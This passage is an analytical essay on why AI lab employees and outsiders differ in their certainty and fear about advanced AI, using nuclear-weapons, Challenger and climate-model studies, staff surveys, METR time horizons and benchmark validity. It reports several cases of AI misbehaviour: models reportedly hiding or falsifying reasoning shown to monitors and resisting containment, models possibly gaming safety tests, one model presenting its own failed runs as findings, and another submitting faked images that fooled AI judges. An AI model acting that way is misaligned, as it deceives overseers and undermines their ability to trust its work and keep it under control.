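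On this account, core scientists stay uncertain because they have to answer rivals, not because they work near the equipment. Researchers in a laboratory where everyone agrees could therefore work closely with a technology and still be as certain as the public.

### Insiders who came to feel safe

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists at one of America's two laboratories for designing nuclear weapons. He had been an anti-nuclear activist and had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he was surprised to find that the scientists did not fear the weapons they created. An unexpected number of them were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War.

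Nuclear tests helped to produce this calm. A designer predicted how a device would behave, watched the prediction come true and felt in control of the device. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), a review of Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*, explains that overcoming the technical obstacles strengthened a shared belief that competent people could control atomic weapons. The scientists extended this confidence to politics, and many believed that deterrence would prevent anyone from ever using their bombs. But a successful test is evidence only that a bomb explodes as designed, not that a president will stay calm in a crisis.

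Direct experience did not affect everyone the same way. Gusterson contrasts three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One found the result spectacular. Another was stunned, felt a heaviness and had misgivings about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, although the explosion he saw was smaller, and he eventually gave up weapons work.

Gusterson puts more weight on the laboratory's influence than on such departures. He writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage from his book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. He also quotes a former administrator's impression that most employees had simply needed a job and had thought little about the morality of the work. The administrator had since joined the anti-nuclear movement, so he was not neutral, but if he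 was right, the laboratory did not need to recruit people who were already enthusiastic about nuclear weapons.

The staff's technical judgement also shifted with the laboratory's circumstances. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson recalls that in the 1980s Livermore insisted it could not vouch for ageing weapons without exploding some. In 1993, when the government was deciding whether to end testing, a laboratory director offered to manage without tests in return for the same resources. The government agreed and initially spent $4.5 billion a year on lasers, supercomputers and other equipment. Within a decade, Livermore's staff had come to agree that testing was unnecessary. The new equipment may have justified much of this change, but the director made his offer before most of the equipment existed.

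MIT News reports that older scientists still thought bombs had to be exploded to test them, while younger ones believed they could simulate some aspects of a test. A senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly confident in his own judgement. The new laser facility soon gave the sceptics some support by producing less energy than the codes predicted. Its main goal was a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser put in. It reached that goal only in December 2022, ten years after its former director had said it would.

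The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that false security developed more slowly at NASA, the American space agency. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one. They judged the risk acceptable because they had calculated that a ring could survive worse erosion and because each joint had a second ring as a backup. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

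Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She also found that engineers had taken part in the decisions that made the damage seem normal. Some engineers did grow alarmed. The night before the launch, staff at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because the coldest previous launch had produced the worst leak of gas past a ring. They could not prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged them, and their own managers overruled them.

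The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers gave figures around 1 in 100, while managers went as low as 1 in 100,000. This split looks much like the one MacKenzie describes between makers and committed users. The shuttle's record could not have shown which estimate was right. Before Challenger's last flight, there had been 24 missions without a loss. The chance of that record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. The record was only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate, which is very weak evidence that the shuttle was a thousand times safer than the engineers thought.

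### Makers who trust their own models

In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen concluded that the people who build general circulation models, the computer models that project climate change, were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. She drew on interviews and on observing modellers at work with other atmospheric scientists. Her conclusion challenges the advice that the missile and shuttle cases might suggest, that an outsider should find the engineers and believe them.

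Lahsen also found that makers and users are hard to tell apart. Many groups contribute to a climate model, so a scientist who writes the code for clouds may have to take the code for oceans on trust. MacKenzie's graph gives each person a single distance from the technology, so it has no good place for someone who makes one part of a model and uses the rest. She therefore called for an account with more dimensions, which could also change over time.

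Lahsen's finding is about who notices faults in climate models, and it does not imply that the models exaggerated warming. A modeller can overlook a fault that makes projected warming too low as easily as one that makes it too high. For AI, the finding means that a developer's worry or calm about a system is not reliable simply because they built it.

### What would these studies predict about AI staff?

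MacKenzie asked whether people trusted a missile to work as claimed, whereas Coxon and Hubinger fear that AI will work far too well and that nobody will be able to control it. Doubting a technology can be reassuring, since a missile that misses enemy silos is less useful for a surprise attack. To apply MacKenzie's certainty trough to AI, we have to say which claim people doubt.

| Claim | Likely committed users, whom the trough predicts will be surest | Effect of makers' doubts on their fear of catastrophe |
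|---|---|---|
| Today's models do what the company advertises | Sales staff, investors and firms that have built products on the models | Unclear, since an unreliable model may be either weak or hard to control |
| AI will soon become vastly more capable | Investors and campaigners who rely on the labs' forecasts | Less fear |
| Developers can keep such an AI under control | Executives and officials whose plans depend on the safety methods | More fear |

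Doubting that AI will become vastly more capable makes catastrophe seem less likely, while doubting that developers can control it makes catastrophe seem more likely. A maker with both doubts might see a 50% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable and a 40% chance that developers would then lose control disastrously, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. A committed user who is surer of both capability and control might say 90% and 10%, which gives 9%, so the maker is more worried. But if the maker's 50% fell to 20%, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, and the user would be slightly more worried. These invented numbers show that the trough alone can't predict which group fears catastrophe more.

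AI's opponents don't fit the graph well either. Goldwater attacked missiles because he thought they might not work. Newport has similar doubts about superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building it because they are convinced it would work. Some of the AI industry's strongest opponents are more certain of the technology's capability than many people who work in the industry.

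Collins's phrase "distance lends enchantment" predicts how certain people will be, which is different from how worried they are. Someone who gives a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe is less certain of the outcome than someone who says 0.1% or 95%. If Collins is right, lab staff should tend towards middling figures and outsiders towards the extremes. Suppose ten lab employees all say 10%, while nine outsiders say 0.1% and a tenth says 95%. The averages are almost the same, 10% and 9.6%, but every outsider is much more certain than the lab employees. The public statements of Hubinger, Amodei, Newport and Yudkowsky fit the prediction, but journalists seek out people with striking opinions, so these four examples are weak evidence.

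It is also unclear who the core scientists are. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority outside their specialism. An engineer who trains language models is a core scientist on the question of how such models learn. But whether an AI could engineer a pathogen, or whether governments would stop it in time, depends on biology and politics. On those questions, the same engineer may be one of the neighbours who get their information from digests.

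Gusterson's work suggests that AI lab staff will become calmer as their models repeatedly behave as predicted, and that the workplace affects how worried people are more than the hazard does. Livermore taught its scientists that competent people could control the bomb, but an AI lab whose leaders talk openly about extinction may teach its recruits the opposite about AI. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb has no aims of its own and cannot deceive its designers, whereas an AI might pass a safety test because it recognised that it was being tested.

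If Vaughan's account applies, staff will come to see each incident as normal, and a break-out like those in the summer of 2026 will cause less alarm the fifth time. Researchers could check this by comparing the limits that companies set in advance with what they do when a model exceeds them. If a company repeatedly investigates, finds a reason to tolerate the case and moves the limit, it is repeating what happened with the O-rings. But a company might also relax a limit because better evidence showed it was too strict, so researchers would have to check the reasons too.

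The closest counterparts to Lahsen's modellers are in the labs. Someone who works on pretraining builds one stage of a model, gets its safety results from another team, and may use the finished model to write code all day. They could be too confident about the model's future abilities, its safety, or both. A customer who has watched the same model fail at an ordinary task for months may know of a weakness that its makers have missed.

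### Does the UCL survey show that distance lends enchantment?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis and that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Supporting this would require measures of how close each researcher is to the technology and how certain each one is, but the published analysis has neither.

The paper compares answers by gender, sector, belief that AGI is inevitable, optimism and opinions about the public's understanding. Sector is a poor measure of closeness to frontier models, since most firms don't train them. The team also asked how much each person's job involved AI. About 3,200 people answered "mostly", 850 "somewhat" and 200 "slightly". These groups would allow at least a crude comparison, but the paper doesn't report their opinions separately.

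The evidence for uncertainty is the wide variety of worries that researchers named. But their answers would also vary widely if each researcher were sure about a different danger. The team also had no answers from the public to the same open question, so it can't say that researchers' worries were more varied than those of people further from the technology.

Where the paper compares researchers with the public, the results are mixed. Less than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Collins expects sweeping judgements like this from people far from a technology. But when asked whether companies should need permission to train models on public text and images, only 5% of researchers chose "don't know", compared with 25% of the public. In the survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, 45.9% of the public had "ambiguous"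 opinions about AI's risks and benefits, compared with 28.8% of scientists. These figures don't refute the hypothesis, since people can have an opinion about copyright without being certain how a technology works, but they make it hard to say that the survey supports it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that because the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it, we should be sceptical of anyone with a political or financial stake in it. The advice is sensible but doesn't follow, since the closest people can have a stake too. Those closest to frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and the missile makers MacKenzie studied had doubts even though their careers depended on missiles.

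Marks's claim about senior staff does not necessarily contradict the earlier research, because seniority and closeness to the technology are different things. At NASA, more senior people gave lower estimates of the danger, whereas at the AI labs they apparently give higher ones. But a chief scientist may read training results every morning, while a chief executive gets a summary of an incident that a junior engineer traced. Marks did not separate senior scientists from executives. If the worried senior people are mainly scientists who know how poorly the safety methods work, they resemble MacKenzie's makers. If they are mainly executives, their alarm may come from the same kind of simplified report that reassured NASA's managers, but with a more frightening message.

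## How does watching test scores rise change what engineers expect?

An engineer at an AI company who works on one part of a model learns how the whole model is doing largely from its test scores, which tend to rise with each new version. Outsiders can see many of the same scores. But past scores don't show how far the trend will continue, so people who agree on them can still expect very different things.

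### How AI research came to run on scores

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and ten digits and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman offered a copy to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. One method had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own test but scored only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on their cards.

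Highleyman warned that the cards were an incomplete and temporary standard, but other laboratories used them because they were available and everyone else was using them. Orr and Kang trace the practice through the 1980s, when the US government promoted shared datasets as the proper way to measure progress, and the 2000s, when Netflix offered a million dollars for the best recommendation algorithm. They argue that machine learning has become a kind of sport, with standard rules and public rankings. The vague idea of a "task" came to mean a dataset, "performance" an accuracy score, and "progress" a leaderboard.

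Researchers in most sciences reach agreement slowly, through peer review and citation, and they weigh several qualities at once. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* presents AI research as a striking exception. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the argument of the sociologists Koch and Peterson that rewarding test scores narrowed the field. Deep learning scores rise reliably when researchers add data and computing power, so the method did well under this system, and several rival approaches faded after about 2014. Koch and Peterson write that for a researcher who needs a record score to get published, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

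People trained in this culture have good reason to expect the next model to score higher than the last, since they have seen this happen throughout their careers. A habit of trusting scores can help explain why AI researchers in general expect progress. It doesn't explain why some of them fear that progress, because academics who doubt the danger trained in the same culture and watched the same leaderboards.

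### What a time horizon measures

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long-term progress because their scores stop at 100%. As models approach that limit, their scores level off and researchers move on to a harder test. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoided this problem by putting human working time, which has no upper limit, on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

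Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR timed the 228 tasks behind the version of its chart used until May 2026. The tasks were mostly software jobs, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. METR recruited software engineers and timed their attempts, typically about four per task, and a program scored the results. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours would give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

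Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times. METR ignored how long the model took and recorded only whether it succeeded. In the original method, METR fitted a curve for each model that relates its probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

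Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would complete half of the 27-hour tasks and a third of the 54-hour tasks, and would reach 80% success only on tasks of under seven hours. The halving rate is invented for this example, but at any realistic rate, a manager who handed over a 27-hour job and left for the week would be taking a big risk.

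METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release date isn't used to calculate the horizon, so the exponential growth is a finding about these tasks rather than a product of the method. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

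The METR graph has strongly shaped expectations about AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called the graph many people's "first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, which Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders joined. Many engineers first see the graph when someone they follow reposts it, so they get the evidence and that person's opinion of it together.

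### From 27 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. That is 6.2 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those doublings take nine to ten months. By this estimate, public models will complete half of all month-long tasks by about September 2027, and half of all year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028.

Anyone can do this sum on the back of an envelope, which is part of the chart's appeal. It makes several assumptions.

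- The pace holds. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. If the doubling time went back to seven months, models would need a year and a half to reach the working month.
- The starting point is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were shakier, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27 hours would put the working month anywhere from five to 14 months away.
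- Every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks in the range from two to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the models, so a small gain in ability carried a model a long way up the chart. There could be another easy stretch between a day and a month, or a very hard one.
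- Somebody can test it. Four human attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would take 33,400 hours, nearly 17 years of one person's work. The tasks would also need answers that a program can check.
- Other work keeps up. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

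These uncertainties don't all point towards slower progress. For example, METR's original method left out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The calculation is a reasonable first guess about software tasks, and engineers would need a reason to ignore it. Whether it is evidence about a loss of human control is a separate question.

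### What staff see at work

People inside a lab also see the change shown in the chart in their own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This very likely affects what lab employees expect from the next few years.

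Programmers who judge AI by what it has done to their own work, though, are looking at one of the areas where it has improved fastest. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the measured acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately targeted these subjects. Computers can also easily check the answers, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for getting things right.

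Daily use also shows people the failures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he gets a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. The 26.7 hours is his reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and he acknowledges objections to the comparison, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, someone who spends all day correcting agents could easily be less impressed than someone who sees only the benchmark charts.

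Staff also see things that outsiders can't check. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions support the idea that insiders know more. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. So outsiders might still disagree about what the evidence meant even if they saw all of it.

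On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. She also reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that one such model had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. In internal tests, according to her article, the same advances made models difficult or even impossible to contain. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

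Two dozen sources, not all of whom work at these companies, can't show how common this opinion is among the companies' roughly 16,000 employees. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

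The sources described models becoming more capable while the methods for controlling them stopped working. Rising benchmark scores show only the gain in capability. An engineer who saw the same scores but also saw safety tests go well might expect AI to become just as capable and fear it much less.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has documented unusually clearly how new results changed her expectations. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March she felt her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

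Cotra knew that estimate was rough, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to the January forecast she had come to regard as too cautious. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but that forecast looks rather good. One striking result may have led an experienced forecaster to revise her expectations too much.

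Cotra changed her mind a second time after METR's study of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and it attributed most of the current speed to AI automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calls the study the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, bigger than the break-in at Hugging Face. She did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

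Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Some of that progress comes from additional computing power, so the part that comes from better methods must be going perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both people and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed-up in people's work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic staff had informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra describes hers as very uncertain, and informal estimates from enthusiastic users are a weak check on it. She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

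Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could accelerate its own development, read the same METR study. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says he moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep speeding up until it produced superintelligence. The new evidence convinced him that better models do far more research work than he had thought. He learned less from it about whether that work would eventually stall for lack of computing power to run experiments.

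Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join Berkeley's faculty, was not surprised by METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he had expected models to fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed the more creative tests. Cotra and Davidson were responding to a different METR report, but all three had plenty of recent evidence to choose from. A person who expects AI to accelerate will probably find the Anthropic study more important than the failed evaluations.

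These accounts are better evidence than a remark at a party, because the writers explain which result changed their views and by how much. They are also a biased sample. Cotra and Davidson were working on advanced AI long before 2026, and people whose opinions haven't changed have little reason to write a post about it. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 is stronger evidence in one respect, since he came from outside the community that was already worried, although the models that alarmed him were far weaker than today's.

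### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

In August, Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults about AI. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the Korean summary of the results, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The survey is the best available test of whether staff expect more from AI simply because they know better what it can do. The results suggest otherwise, since better knowledge should also have led staff to disagree with the public about what AI can do now.

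People who agree about how capable today's models are can still expect very different futures. Two people might both accept that the best public models had a horizon of five hours in January 2026 and 27 hours in November. If one assumes that models will keep gaining 2.2 hours a month, she will expect a horizon of about 135 hours at the end of 2030, which is less than a working month. If the other assumes that the horizon will double every 3.6 months, he will expect roughly 340,000 hours, or 170 years of one person's work.

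The survey's economic results show a similar gap. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 5.4%, an economy doubles in about 13 years; at 17.1%, it takes a little over four. Beliefs about how much time AI saves were the largest source of this difference. Sacher and colleagues also found that only one US worker in 20 thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their job by 2030, while most of the staff thought it could take over that much of their own.

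The results count against the simplest version of common exposure, in which the public would share the staff's expectations if it knew what today's models can do. Several other explanations remain possible. Staff may have been thinking of unreleased models when they answered, or may have seen so many improvements that another one seems normal. They may have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress, or picked up the expectation from colleagues. Staff and the public may also understand current abilities differently even when they agree about them, because knowing that AI can write software is different from having watched it finish a week's work overnight.

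The 1,334 employees who replied were only about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce, based on July's LinkedIn count, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to reply. They all work for one company, which ran the survey itself. The Nobel question was about what AI will be able to do, so a person could say yes without expecting a discovery to have happened by then. People may also disagree about which discoveries deserve a prize.

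A fairer comparison would be with programmers outside the labs who work with AI agents all day. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) puts people who build AI and people who use it obsessively in the same worried group, while most of the public finds it only modestly useful. If heavy users outside the labs expect as much as Anthropic's staff, using the models probably matters more than working for the company. Repeating the survey would also help, because it took place three months before the public learned that an unreleased model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If many more US adults now expect a Nobel-level discovery, lack of news explains part of the gap.

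These answers don't show how many of the staff are afraid. An employee who expects a model to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be delighted, since the discovery could be a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as fast as possible. To find out whether employees who expect such a discovery are also afraid, Anthropic would have to ask the same employees whether they think anyone will be able to control a model that can make one.

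## Does rapid progress on benchmarks show that the feared capabilities are coming?

An engineer who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is extrapolating from a trend. Expecting a catastrophe as well requires several more claims about what a very capable AI could do and how it would behave. Test scores are good evidence for some of these claims and poor evidence for others.

People who fear a catastrophe mostly have three abilities in mind.

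- Long independent action in open settings. The AI works for weeks or months without supervision, in places where people, companies and other programs react to what it does.
- AI research without human direction. The AI writes the code, and also chooses the problems, designs the experiments and judges the results.
- Pursuit of aims against human control. The AI works towards something its overseers don't want, and hides this or resists when they try to stop it.

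A benchmark task has a fixed end and a scoring rule, so it can test only parts of these abilities. Getting from a rising score to a catastrophe takes five inferences:

1. A model with a higher score has more of the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
2. A model with more of that ability is also better at real work.
3. Models that get better at real research work will eventually improve AI without people.
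4. The improvement continues until AI is far more capable than any human.
5. People lose control of it.

If each of the five inferences had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were right would be about 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. These numbers are only illustrations, and AI could also cause a catastrophe by another route, such as deliberate misuse.

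### Do the tests measure what they are meant to measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, the latest from 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark worked.

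Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the other papers couldn't easily tell whether a model's two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half of all the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

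AIME, for example, is a mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could therefore do very well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models found difficult.

Flaws like these can also hide a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model that solved the problem could still be marked wrong for its formatting. Poor construct validity is a reason to trust scores less, but it doesn't show that the scores are too high.

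Many of these tests are now too easy to be useful, but newer ones have problems too. Epoch AI's latest reviews, announced in October 2026, covered eight benchmarks. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to grade the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other, and should agree less closely with scores on tests of something else. Epoch's results roughly fit this pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude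 Fable 5.1. This is mild evidence that the tests distinguish one skill from another, and a reason not to treat a mathematics score as a measure of general intelligence.

The most dramatic recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive puzzles. According to a reader's comment on a Cal Newport post, the best models scored no more than 2% early in 2026. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 99.9%. The software company MindStudio points out on its blog that OpenAI ran its model with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in the comparison were tested under less favourable conditions. The team behind the test still considered the result a step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

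Even a valid test may not show how much better a model has become. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts test scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark takes a bigger gain in ability than going from 80% to 90%. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence that AI is improving exponentially or that progress is running out.

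### From test questions to paid work

Exam results help employers judge job candidates because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. This is less reliably true of AI models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best models as "jagged", meaning that they perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Passing a law exam is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

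In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so the score did not mean that the models could do 65% of the job.

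In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their response limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a hurried manager might have believed.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable about 82%, so the benchmarks evidently missed something important for office work.

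The results only partly support the sceptics. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI does well lowers the average score.

AI agents also have low but rapidly rising success rates on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates the launch to October 2025 and the newer results to July 2026.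 Anthropic has since released more capable models.

Part of that improvement came from the way the Center set up the agents. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Longer software tasks are usually harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the index's wider range of work, which includes architecture and animation. METR's time horizons may therefore be a poor guide outside software.

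The Center also tried AI judges, which overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. Companies that use AI to evaluate AI's work could overrate it too.

AI companies also measure how well their agents do their researchers' work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finished research tasks without help.

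Coding agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

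Benchmarks suggest much greater ability than this. Naam compared the same models on benchmarks and on company work. The task length at which they succeed 80% of the time was 33 times longer in his benchmark-based estimate than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than in Google's. He suggests the gap exists because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark, which tends to exclude messy ones. This fits Epoch's finding that the models it tested did better at clearly defined work than at work that called for judgement. Benchmarks seem to reflect a real improvement in AI's ability to do such work, but to overstate how good it already is.

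### From research help to self-improvement

OpenAI announced in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

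*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI was still describing humans as "central to AI development". People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Epoch's models did badly at these parts of research. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them a poor choice to run a research programme.

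AI can speed up its own development before it can do research alone. The blogger dotterrer, in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, argues that self-improvement has already begun with people involved, because engineers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them work faster. But people still limit the speed. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

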